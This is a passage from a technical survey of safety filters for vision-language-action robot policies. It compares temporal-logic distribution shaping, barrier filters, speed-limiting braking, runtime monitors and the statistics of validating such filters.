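Many of these models output a chunk, a sequence of actions that the robot carries out before the model receives a new image. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal and Raghunathan, 2026) filters a VLA called $\pi_{0.5}$ that returns ten movement commands at a time, about half a second of motion. The filter checks each command against the measured state just before the robot executes it, but the policy cannot react to a correction until the next chunk. The commands are relative movements, so a correction also shifts every later position in the chunk. If the filter moves the gripper 3 centimetres sideways on the second command to avoid a glass, the remaining eight commands leave the gripper 3 centimetres off, and it may close beside the block it was meant to pick up.

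A correction can also move the robot into a state outside its training data. People usually record demonstrations without a safety filter, so the policy has no examples of how to continue after one intervenes. Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, measured the effect on a real arm that sorted blocks while a person reached into the workspace. With a barrier filter, the diffusion policy completed the task in 43 per cent of runs, compared with 80 per cent with a filter that only slowed the arm. The barrier filter often pushed the arm into regions outside the training data, and the policy struggled to recover.

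Predicates also become harder to compute. The running example assumes a known position, but to enforce "keep away from the glass", a program has to find the glass in an image and estimate its position and shape. A margin can cover a small position error, but it does not help if the program misses the glass or tracks the wrong object.

### Removing actions that make the formula impossible

Filtering is simpler if the model chooses from a finite list of actions. *Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models* (Yüksel and Aksaray, 2026) uses navigation models that assign a probability to each of six moves: forward or backward by 0.2 metres, and left or right turns of 6 or 30 degrees. The filter changes these probabilities before the robot picks an action.

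The filter needs a backup policy whose only purpose is to satisfy the formula. For each possible action, it simulates that action followed by the backup policy until the end of the formula's horizon. It then computes the robustness of the whole trajectory, including the part the robot has already driven. Let $S$ be the set of actions for which this robustness is positive, $\pi_{\text{FM}}$ the model's distribution and $\pi$ the new one. The filter solves

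$$\min_{\pi}\ \sum_{a} \pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{FM}}(a)} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{a \in S}\pi(a) = 1.$$

The cost is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. If $Z$ is the total probability that the model gives to the actions in $S$, the cost of any permitted $\pi$ equals

$$\sum_{a \in S} \pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{FM}}(a)/Z} \;-\; \ln Z.$$

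The first term is never negative, and it is zero when $\pi(a) = \pi_{\text{FM}}(a)/Z$. The best solution therefore sets the probability of every action outside $S$ to zero and divides the remaining probabilities by $Z$.

Suppose the robot in the running example has a top speed of 0.5, makes one decision per second and can only move up, left or right, or stay still. The model always ranks moving up highest, and the backup policy always moves right. To satisfy the formula, the robot must be within 5 units of the target's centre at second 15.

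| Action | Model's probability | At second 3, from (0, 1.5): final distance | New probability | At second 4, from (0, 2): final distance | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0.6 | 4.92 | 0.75 | 5.59 | 0 |
| Left | 0.2 | 5.22 | 0 | 5.85 | 0 |
| Stay | 0.1 | 4.74 | 0.125 | 5.39 | 0 |
| Right | 0.1 | 4.27 | 0.125 | 4.92 | 1 |

At second 3, the filter removes only the move to the left, and the KL divergence is $-\ln 0.8 \approx 0.22$. If the robot then moves up, the filter has to force a move that the model gave a 10 per cent probability, and the divergence rises to 2.3.

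The guarantee depends on recursive feasibility. If the backup policy can satisfy the formula from the start, $S$ is never empty, because every action in $S$ leaves the backup policy able to satisfy the formula. The method enforces deadlines because the simulation runs to the end of the horizon, and it also handles nested formulas and the "until" operator. In one demonstration, a robot told to "find an alarm clock" also had to check the stove before docking at a charger, dock within 150 steps, stay docked for ten steps and keep out of the bathroom. It met all of these requirements and then found a clock in the bedroom.

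The main test required the robot to visit three regions in any order within 180 steps and avoid two others while it searched for a laptop. Yüksel and Aksaray ran three models with two backup policies, 200 times each, and every filtered run satisfied the formula. The unfiltered models, which had no information about the formula, never satisfied it. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the robot completed the search.

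| Model | Training | Unfiltered | Filtered, funnel-based backup | Filtered, TGPO backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPOC | Imitation | 81.5 | 71.5 | 59.0 |
| PoliFormer | Reinforcement learning | 100 | 97.5 | 85.0 |
| FLaRe | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 100 | 99.0 | 95.5 |

SPOC, which learned only by imitation, loses the most, as expected if corrections lead to unfamiliar states. A weak backup policy also restricts the model more than necessary, because the filter deletes any action from which that policy would fail, even if another controller could still succeed.

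The proof predicts a satisfaction rate of 100 per cent when the simulated robot's motion matches the filter's model exactly, so these runs are weak evidence about a physical robot. The proof requires deterministic, exactly known dynamics, and the method also needs a map of the walls and the regions in the formula. If a wheel slips and $S$ becomes empty, the program switches to the backup policy with no guarantee of satisfying the formula.

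The finite action set is also essential. Checking six moves over 180 steps requires about a thousand simulated steps, which takes little compute. If a robot arm's command has seven components with only five possible values each, there are 78,125 possible commands and $5^{70}$ possible chunks of ten commands.

### Looking one step ahead

*SafeDec* (Kapoor, Ganlath and colleagues, 2025) had already used STL to filter the same kind of model. *Constrained Decoding for Robot Foundation Models* describes the method, which simulates candidate actions with an approximate dynamics model and evaluates the STL formula while the robot model selects an action. The hard version rules out violating actions, while the robust version uses the formula's robustness to make them less likely. Kapoor and colleagues tested the method on SPOC, PoliFormer and FLaRe.

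According to Yüksel and Aksaray, SafeDec predicts only the next state, so it can enforce "never enter the bedroom" but not a deadline. In the running example, a one-step check removes no actions at second 4, because the deadline is 11 seconds away and no action can violate the formula within one second. The check detects the violation only at the last step, when the robot is too far away to meet the deadline. Even for "always" requirements, one step is enough only if the robot can stop within that step, which the cart in the earlier braking example could not do.

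An action can also satisfy the safety rule and leave the model unable to finish its own task. Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *A Safe Action Is Not Enough*, show a selected run in which a robot had to find an apple. The unfiltered policy failed with a safety cost of 23. SafeDec's robust version kept the cost down to 3 but ended the run without the apple, and their own method found it at a cost of 11. In its simplest form, their ideal rule is

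$$\pi(a) \propto \pi_{\text{FM}}(a) \cdot P(\text{safe completion} \mid a),$$

where $P$ is the probability that the model itself will finish safely after action $a$. Yüksel and Aksaray's rule has the same form, but its second factor is 1 or 0, depending on whether the backup policy can satisfy the formula. Their factor protects the formula, while the one in Nguyen and colleagues' rule also accounts for whether the model can complete its own task.

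Computing $P$ exactly is too slow during a run, so the practical method rescores a few candidate actions only when an alarm triggers. In six simulated settings, it lowered the mean safety cost by 1.9 to 57.5 per cent, and task success stayed within 2.5 percentage points of the unfiltered policy's. It does not enforce deadlines, and it gives no hard guarantee because the robot can still take an action that leads to a dead end if the alarm misses it.

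### Barrier filters for robot arms

For continuous commands, the filter can again solve a QP. Two recent filters enclose parts of the arm and nearby objects in ellipsoids and use barriers to keep them apart. The filter also needs input identifying which object the robot may touch, because otherwise it would stop the robot from picking anything up.

In *Your Model Already Knows*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the VLA itself to identify the object the arm is about to approach. An attention head is a part of the network that weights different regions of the image, and one head in $\pi_{0.5}$ concentrates on that object. At every step, the filter exempts the object and treats all others as obstacles. If no object clearly stands out in the head's attention, the filter treats them all as obstacles.

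With moving obstacles, the filter reduced the robot's average collision rate across four groups of simulated tasks from 76 to 27 per cent. A simpler filter, which had the obstacle's true position at the start but never updated it, reduced the rate only to 71 per cent. With stationary obstacles, the simpler filter did slightly better than the first filter, with collisions in 21 per cent of runs compared with 27 per cent.

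This design makes the filter less independent of the policy. The attention head shows what the policy is heading for, which may not be what the user asked for. If the policy mistakes a glass for the cup it should pick up, the filter will exempt the glass. The barrier also covers only the gripper end of the arm, so the forearm can still knock something over.

Agarwal and Raghunathan's filter also protects the wrist and forearm, which reduced collisions with stationary objects from 31 to 25 per cent of runs. Across six conditions, most with a moving object, the full system reduced collisions from 66 to 27 per cent, while task success barely changed, from 63 to 61 per cent. In these figures, a run counts as a collision if the protected object moved more than a millimetre, even if the robot never touched it. When only recorded contacts are counted, the rate fell from 54 to 13 per cent. A real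 arm touched the object in 3 of 16 runs with the filter and 11 of 16 without it.

Better vision would not eliminate the remaining collisions. In the condition where the object moved farthest, the filter had a collision rate of 22 per cent using cameras and 18 per cent when it was given the object's exact shape and motion. When the QP has no solution, the robot executes the policy's command unchanged. The paper presents the reduction in collisions as an empirical result, not a guarantee.

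Both filters enforce only geometric avoidance. A designer could impose a deadline on the gripper by adding a shrinking barrier for its position to the same QP, but neither paper tests this.

### Slowing down along the planned path

PACS, a filter by Römer and colleagues, changes only the arm's speed, which keeps the arm out of positions unfamiliar to the policy. It turns the policy's chunk of actions into a smooth trajectory through the chunk's waypoints. At each safety check, it computes everywhere the person could be, given limits on human speed and measurement error. The arm continues only if it could afterwards brake to a stop along the same path without harmful contact. Otherwise, it carries out the last braking manoeuvre that passed the check. The policy receives images and joint angles but no explicit velocities, so slowing or stopping the arm does not give it unusual inputs.

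On the real arm, the unfiltered policies led to unsafe states 56 per cent of the time on average. PACS eliminated these violations, and task success stayed at about 80 per cent. In simulation, PACS succeeded in about 70 per cent of runs, the same as its trajectory controller without braking, while the barrier filter succeeded in 4 per cent. An ordinary controller without a filter succeeded in 91 per cent. PACS's lower success rate seems to come from converting the actions into joint trajectories rather than from braking.

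The barrier filter's poor result with Römer and colleagues' diffusion policies does not carry over to every policy. Agarwal and Raghunathan's filter hardly changed the task success of $\pi_{0.5}$, possibly because $\pi_{0.5}$ had much broader training than the diffusion policies, which learned from 50 to 200 demonstrations per task. The tasks and the barrier filters also differed.

PACS provably prevents unsafe contact within its assumed limits, but it doesn't account for deadlines, and its braking makes them harder to meet. In the running example with a top speed of 0.5, the robot has 5 seconds to spare. If a person blocks its path for 6 seconds, the robot misses its deadline even though the filter has worked correctly. To protect the deadline, the filter would also have to track the spare time and let the robot leave the path before that time runs out.

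Another approach uses the formula to guide a diffusion policy as it generates actions. In *Temporal Logic Guidance for Action-Only Diffusion Policies with World Models*, Zoellner, Manganaris and Paleja (2026) use a learned model to predict where the actions will lead. They compute the robustness of the prediction and use the gradient of that robustness to steer each refinement step. In a simulated task of moving a can, violations fell from over 80 per cent with the baseline methods to 4 per cent, and the robot always completed the task. Robustness can represent a deadline, but the gradient only pushes the actions towards satisfying the formula and does not enforce it.

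### Giving the formula to the model

A model can also take the formula as an input. *Logic-VLA* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adapts $\pi_{0.5}$ to fly a simulated drone according to both an instruction and an STL formula. An encoder converts the formula's structure into inputs for the model. The model first learns to imitate flights that satisfy their formulas, then trains on matched pairs of flights to prefer the one that satisfies the formula.

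| Formulas in the test | Satisfied without the formula as input | Satisfied by Logic-VLA |
|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | 41.3% | 82.0% |
| New numbers, familiar structure | 50.0% | 74.8% |
| New structure | 56.8% | 82.0% |

The drone's success at its original task fell by at most 1.8 percentage points. Training the model to directly maximise robustness worked less well. One version satisfied 78.8 per cent of the familiar formulas but completed only 45 per cent of its tasks, because it kept increasing the margin after the drone had satisfied the formula.

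The formulas can contain deadlines, but nothing checks the model's actions against them during a flight. Logic-VLA therefore gives no guarantee for any particular run, and about a fifth to a quarter of the flights violated their formulas. The model also executes 40 actions, or four seconds of flight, before it receives new images. A designer could add a filter to correct the model's actions. The filter would probably make fewer corrections than it would for a model that ignores the formula, but the paper does not test this.

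| Method | Deadlines | What the guarantee depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution shaping (Yüksel and Aksaray) | Enforced | Exact model, known map, finite actions, a backup policy that works from the start |
| SafeDec (Kapoor and colleagues) | Not enforced | Correct prediction of the next state, for rules that a one-step check can protect |
| Attention-guided barrier (Park and colleagues) | Geometric avoidance only | Correct target and obstacle positions, and a solvable QP |
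| Multi-link barrier (Agarwal and Raghunathan) | Geometric avoidance only | Fixed object, exact state and geometry, and a solvable QP |
| PACS (Römer and colleagues) | Not enforced; limits contact | Bounds on human motion, measurement and tracking errors |
| Diffusion guidance (Zoellner and colleagues) | Encouraged at most | No hard guarantee |
| Logic-VLA | Learned, not enforced | No guarantee for a run |

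### From a rule in words to a measured signal

Users usually state rules in words. *STeP* (2026) describes a system that translates language into an STL specification and monitors it during execution. In its tests, the VLA SmolVLA often violated additional spatial and temporal requirements even when it completed the basic task. Translation makes deadlines and logic explicit, but each predicate still needs a signal that the robot can measure.

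In Agarwal and Raghunathan's system, a vision-language model names the object to protect, and a detector finds it in the image. In 6 of 624 simulated runs, the model produced a plausible but wrong name, so the filter protected a different object. In such a run, the robot can hit the object it was supposed to avoid even though the filter satisfies the QP's constraints.

*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) trains a network to judge an action directly from images and a rule such as "avoid the milk box", without a temporal logic formula. If the network gives a proposed action too low a safety value, the filter samples alternatives and applies the passing one closest to the original. With camera input, the filter reduced collisions from 76 to 46 per cent in a grasping task, but task success fell from 100 to 40 per cent. In a wiping task,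 collisions fell only from 84 to 72 per cent.

The authors state that the filter does not guarantee satisfaction. Its rules specify objects to avoid or the next block to grasp, without deadlines.

Even this filter depended on ordinary predicates during training, because its training signal came from distances in the simulator. According to the paper, a spilled liquid or an unstable stack does not reduce naturally to a fixed distance. Vision-language models were considered for labelling the failures, but the best of eleven recognised only 56.4 per cent of them, and two recognised none.

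"Do not push a person" is harder to enforce because some contact is allowed. A robot taking a block from someone's hand may have to touch the hand. A filter can enforce the rule only if some measured signal distinguishes pushing from permitted contact.

One workable signal is the robot's kinetic energy, which PACS limits whenever contact is possible. Let $d$ be the gap between the space the robot might occupy and the space the person might occupy, less a small margin. With $E$ for the robot's kinetic energy and $E_{\max}$ for the limit, the predicate function is

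$$h = \max\big(d,\ \kappa\,(E_{\max} - E)\big),$$

where $\kappa > 0$ converts energy into the same units as distance. The condition holds if the two are far enough apart or the robot is moving gently enough. For a hand that is free to move, Römer and colleagues use a limit of 0.265 joules. If the robot could trap the hand against something, the limit is 0.014 joules.

This predicate misclassifies a slow, sustained push as safe. Suppose the moving part of the arm has an effective mass of 5 kilograms and moves at 0.1 metres per second. Its kinetic energy is 0.025 joules, less than a tenth of the limit for a free hand. In three seconds it pushes the person's hand 30 centimetres, and $h$ stays positive throughout.

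A force sensor can catch this case with an added rule that the contact force may not stay above some threshold for more than half a second. That rule would also flag a handover in which the person pulls hard on the block, because the sensor measures a large force whether the robot or the person causes it.

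## Testing a filter and reading reported results

A designer can find many faults before the robot moves. The designer first checks whether the start states lie in the allowed set and whether the barrier is valid across it, then scores trial runs against the original formula, searches for violations, and runs random trials to estimate how often violations occur.

### Checking the barrier before the first run

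The start check must cover every state the robot may start in. In the running example, the barrier $10 - t/3 - \|x-(10,0)\|$ is exactly 0 at $(0,0)$. If the real robot starts anywhere within half a unit of that point, about half of its possible starting positions lie outside the allowed set, and the invariance proof does not cover them. For a system with inertia, the additional functions of the high-order barrier must also be non-negative at the start.

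The next check is that the allowed set contains only acceptable states. *Verification Framework for the Union of Control Barrier Functions* (2026) uses sum-of-squares programming, which proves polynomial inequalities by writing expressions as sums of squares, to search for a proof that no unsafe state has a non-negative barrier value. For a deadline, the corresponding proof would show that every state with $b(x,15) \ge 0$ lies in the target region. If polynomials cannot describe the unsafe region, the paper samples unsafe states instead, which leaves states between the samples unchecked.

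Every allowed state also needs an admissible input. *SafeSpace* (2026) notes that this condition concerns each state separately, and that an optimisation-based controller then joins the inputs into one continuous rule. If each input has its own limit, $|u_i| \le \bar u_i$, the best input is easy to find, because each component can push as hard as possible in the useful direction. With $q = g(x)^{\top}\,\partial b/\partial x$, the check for a moving set becomes

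$$\frac{\partial b}{\partial x}^{\top} f(x) + \sum_i \bar u_i\,|q_i| + \frac{\partial b}{\partial t} \ge -\alpha(b) \quad \text{at every allowed state and time.}$$

Suppose each motor can move the robot at no more than 0.3 units per second along its own axis. The robot can then reach 0.42 on a diagonal approach, which is more than the required $1/3$, but only 0.3 along an axis, so the barrier is invalid. Test runs that happened to approach diagonally would not reveal the problem.

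*Formal Verification of Control Lyapunov-Barrier Functions for Safe Stabilization with Bounded Controls* (2025) uses the same simplification for fixed sets and passes the inequality to dReal, a solver that searches a bounded region for a counterexample. If dReal finds none, the inequality holds throughout the region. A counterexample it reports may be spurious, because the solver works to a numerical tolerance.

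Another way to avoid searching over inputs is to fix a control law that respects the limits and check the barrier under that law, as in *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025). A pass proves that the barrier is valid, because the law supplies the admissible input. A failure may be caused by the law rather than the barrier. If the check passes with a different $\alpha$ from the one used to design the barrier, the filter's $\alpha$ must be at least as permissive as the one that passed.

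This check matters most for learned barriers. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, give two reasons why training can produce an invalid barrier: the chosen network may be unable to represent a valid one, or the training loss may fail to enforce the conditions everywhere. A failed check is still useful when it produces counterexamples that can guide further training. *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Robust Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025) presents a method that alternates training and verification in this way. The method assumes a bounded safe set, continuous dynamics and a separate limit on each input.

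### Scoring the original formula

A separate program should score trial runs by computing the robustness of the original formula. It should use the real state, not the filter's estimate, and sample more often than the filter. The value of $b$ can't replace this score, because a barrier stricter than the formula can be negative in a run that satisfies the formula.

The opposite error is more serious. Suppose the formula requires a visit to the target region between seconds 5 and 15, but the filter's code removes the barrier after any visit. If a fast robot enters the region at second 3 and leaves at second 4, the filter reports no problem, even though that visit was too early to count.

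A high robustness score in an undisturbed run also doesn't show that a controller will meet its requirement under disturbances. In an example by Akella and Ames, a point robot has two seconds to come within 0.1 units of a goal. Its undisturbed run has a robustness of 0.09, close to the maximum of 0.1, but the same controller misses the goal when the robot is disturbed.

### Searching for violations

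Falsification is a search for a start state or a disturbance that makes the system violate its formula. The search minimises robustness, so it can use a run that barely satisfies the formula to choose what to try next. Manganaris and colleagues list stochastic optimisation and reinforcement learning among the methods. Falsification needs fewer assumptions than a proof because it can treat the policy and the filter as a black box, but failing to find a violation doesn't prove that none exists.

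The running example shows why random trials alone are not enough. Let the robot's top speed be 0.5, let the policy propose standing still, and let the filter use $\alpha(b) = b$ with

$$b = 10.92 - 0.4t - \|x-(10,0)\|,$$

which aims for a slightly smaller region, with a radius of 4.92 instead of 5. An unmodelled current of 0.1 units per second pushes the robot towards or away from the target.

If the current's direction is drawn at random ten times a second, the pushes nearly cancel. The robot finishes about 0.08 ± 0.02 units inside the region, and 300 such runs would very probably all succeed. If the current always pushes away from the target, $b$ settles at $-0.1$ and the robot finishes 0.02 units outside. A falsifier would find this case quickly, because each additional push away from the target lowers the robustness.

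For systems with cameras, Manganaris and colleagues describe a two-part search by Dreossi and colleagues. One part searches for perception errors that would make the controller fail, and the other searches for images where the network makes those errors. The same approach would suit a filter that has to find a glass in an image before it can protect the glass.

### Estimating the violation rate

Random trials come last because they estimate a rate for a finished system. If the violation rate is $p$, the probability of $n$ independent runs without a violation is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5 per cent. For 300 runs,

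$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099.$$

No violations in 300 independent trials therefore gives an upper bound of about 1 per cent on the violation rate. For $n$ trials without a violation, the bound is approximately $3/n$, so a bound of 0.1 per cent requires about 3,000 trials. Twenty trials without a violation give a bound of only about 14 per cent. A single violation in 300 trials raises the bound to about 1.6 per cent.

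The bound applies only to the conditions that the trials sampled. In the example with the current, 300 successes under random gusts would support a failure rate below 1 per cent for those gusts, even though every run fails under a steady opposing current. Akella and Ames obtained a bound of 0.3 per cent from 1,000 successful Segway runs of the complete task, but they drew the disturbances from a normal distribution, so the bound does not cover the worst disturbance of the same size.

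The trials must also be independent. A run of 300 control steps is one trial, and 300 runs of one trained policy do not bound the failure rate of a retrained one. If the designer changes the filter after a failure, the trial count restarts. Runs found by falsification are useful for retesting a repaired filter, but they should not be counted when estimating the failure rate.

### What to log

| Quantity | Fault it can reveal |
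|---|---|
| Robustness of the original formula | Negative while $b \ge 0$: the barrier encodes the wrong formula, or the state estimate is wrong. Positive while $b < 0$: the barrier is stricter than the formula |
| Lateness | Slightly late: delay, drift or slack. Never finished: a dead end or a stalled robot |
| Steps without a solution | An invalid barrier, or barriers that conflict |
| Slack used | The same faults, hidden because the filter relaxed its constraint |
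| Size and frequency of corrections | Large and constant: the policy works against the formula, or the barrier is too strict. Rapidly alternating: chattering |
| Reward lost | A filter that is too strict, or a policy that cannot continue after a correction |
| Worst-case solve time | Actions that sometimes arrive after the control step has begun |

The entries are most useful together. With the steady current, the filter finds a solution at every step and uses no slack, so only the negative robustness, a lateness of about 0.05 seconds and a value of $b$ that stays near $-0.1$ indicate an unmodelled drift.

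The unfiltered policy may earn more reward only because it ignores the formula, so to judge how much reward the filter loses, the designer should also compare it with a less restrictive filter that still enforces the formula. The average solve time is not enough to judge speed, because a single slow computation can leave the robot with an outdated action.

### Monitoring while the robot runs

A runtime monitor checks the formula during operation and raises an alarm so that the robot can stop or an operator can take over. It is useful alongside a filter because it can detect that the filter's assumptions have failed.

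A monitor without a model can declare a deadline missed only once it has passed. Yu, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Model Predictive Monitoring of Dynamic Systems for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, use a model to do so earlier. For each step $k$ and each list $I$ of unfinished tasks, they compute a feasible set $X_k^I$, which contains the states from which some inputs can still complete those tasks. The computation runs backwards from the end of the formula:

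$$X_k^I = \bigcup_{I'} \Big( H_k(I,I') \cap \Upsilon\big(X_{k+1}^{I'}\big) \Big).$$

The list $I'$ contains the tasks that remain after step $k$. The set $H_k(I,I')$ contains the states that meet the current conditions and complete exactly the tasks removed from the list, and $\Upsilon(S)$ contains the states from which one step can reach $S$. The sets are computed before the run, so the monitor only has to check whether the current state is in the right one.

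For the running example with a top speed of 0.5, the feasible set is a disc of radius $12.5 - k/2$, the same region as the largest workable barrier. In the earlier case of the invalid barrier $20 - t - \|x-(10,0)\|$ and a policy that drives straight up, the monitor, checking once per second, raises its alarm at second 5, but the QP stays feasible until about second 8.8.

Even that alarm comes too late, because by then no input can complete the task on time. The designer can get a usable warning by computing the sets with a lower top speed. With a top speed of 0.4, the alarm comes at second 3, when the robot can still arrive on time.

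The method assumes a known discrete-time model without disturbances, and it accepts only single temporal operators joined by "and". Nonlinear systems usually require approximate sets. Sets that are too large cause missed alarms, while sets that are too small cause false alarms. The paper recommends the smaller sets for safety-critical systems. The computation grows linearly with formula length but can grow exponentially with the number of state variables.

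In the paper's four simulated case studies, most alarms came well before the deadline. A robot with 20 seconds to visit three regions triggered an alarm at 9.5 seconds on one path and at 13.5 seconds on another, and a spacecraft with a 30-minute deadline triggered one after 9.5 minutes. In the heating example, a room had to reach 20 to 25 °C within 8 minutes and stay in that range from minute 10 to minute 15. At minute 4, the monitor rejected a room that was too cold to warm up in time, which means below about 10.5 °C under the model printed in the paper.

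A second heating alarm, at minute 10, gave no advance warning of a violation. Under the same model, the heater can hold any temperature in the range, so a room outside the feasible set at minute 10 has already violated the formula. The case studies show selected runs and do not report rates of false or missed alarms.

Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, predict what the system is likely to do instead of what it could do. A learned predictor extends the observed states to the end of the formula horizon, and the monitor computes the robustness of the result. Calibration runs show how far such predictions overestimate the real robustness. The monitor subtracts a quantile $C$ of these errors, so that

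$$P\big(\text{real robustness} \ge \text{predicted robustness} - C\big) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

This covers the complete formula, unlike the one-step intervals of the conformal shield for the F-16.

The calibration runs must be independent, but they may come from a simulator that differs from the real system. The method requires a bound $\varepsilon$ on that difference, for example in total variation distance, which is the largest difference between any event's probabilities under the two systems. With $K$ calibration runs, the quantile level rises to $(1 + 1/K)(1 - \delta + \varepsilon)$. For $K = 500$ and $\delta = 0.2$, $C$ is the 401st smallest error without a shift and the 487th smallest with $\varepsilon = 0.172$. If $\varepsilon \ge \delta$, no finite margin works.

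This last condition is restrictive. The value 0.172 comes from an experiment with simulated drones where only the reference speed changed, from 6 to 5.9. A 95 per cent guarantee would need a shift below 0.05, and every shift estimate in the paper is larger than that.

Across 50 repetitions of 100 test runs each, the robust version's coverage was centred above the 80 per cent target. In the multi-drone task, the version without a shift correction fell short of the target. The monitor's computation took 0.045 seconds with five drones and 0.094 seconds with ten, excluding prediction time. A variant that also shows which predicate is at risk took between 0.09 and 7.8 seconds, depending on how it computed its margins.

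Zhao and colleagues estimated the shift from test runs. This is reasonable for validating the theory, but it doesn't provide a bound for a deployed robot. A designer with enough real runs to make that estimate could calibrate on them directly.

The guarantee also holds only on average over all runs, at one chosen moment. Among 100 runs, about 20 may fall below their predicted bound. If the monitor cleared only 40 runs, all 20 could be among them, so half of the cleared runs could violate the formula. Checking repeatedly during a run, or acting on the alarms, requires a new calibration.

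### Questions to ask of a published result

- **Simulation or hardware?** Hardware results are more informative but often come from few runs. Agarwal and Raghunathan's filtered arm touched the protected object in 3 of 16 runs, which is compatible with a contact rate of up to about 42 per cent.
- **Which dynamics?** A point robot that can move in any direction at once satisfies assumptions that a car or a robot arm may violate.
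- **Does late satisfaction count as success?** A filter with slack can reach the charger after the deadline. Rates such as Yüksel and colleagues' 99.56 and 95.2 per cent are hard to interpret without knowing how late the other runs were.
- **Does the tested system match the filter's model?** If it does, a perfect score mainly confirms that the code implements the proof. A test of robustness needs a different mass, delay or disturbance from the one the filter assumes.
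- **Which baseline?** A policy that has never received the formula is easy to beat. A simple filter, such as the rate limiter in the F-16 experiment, is a harder test.
- **Where did the margins come from?** A margin chosen with the help of the test runs can make those runs look better than later ones.
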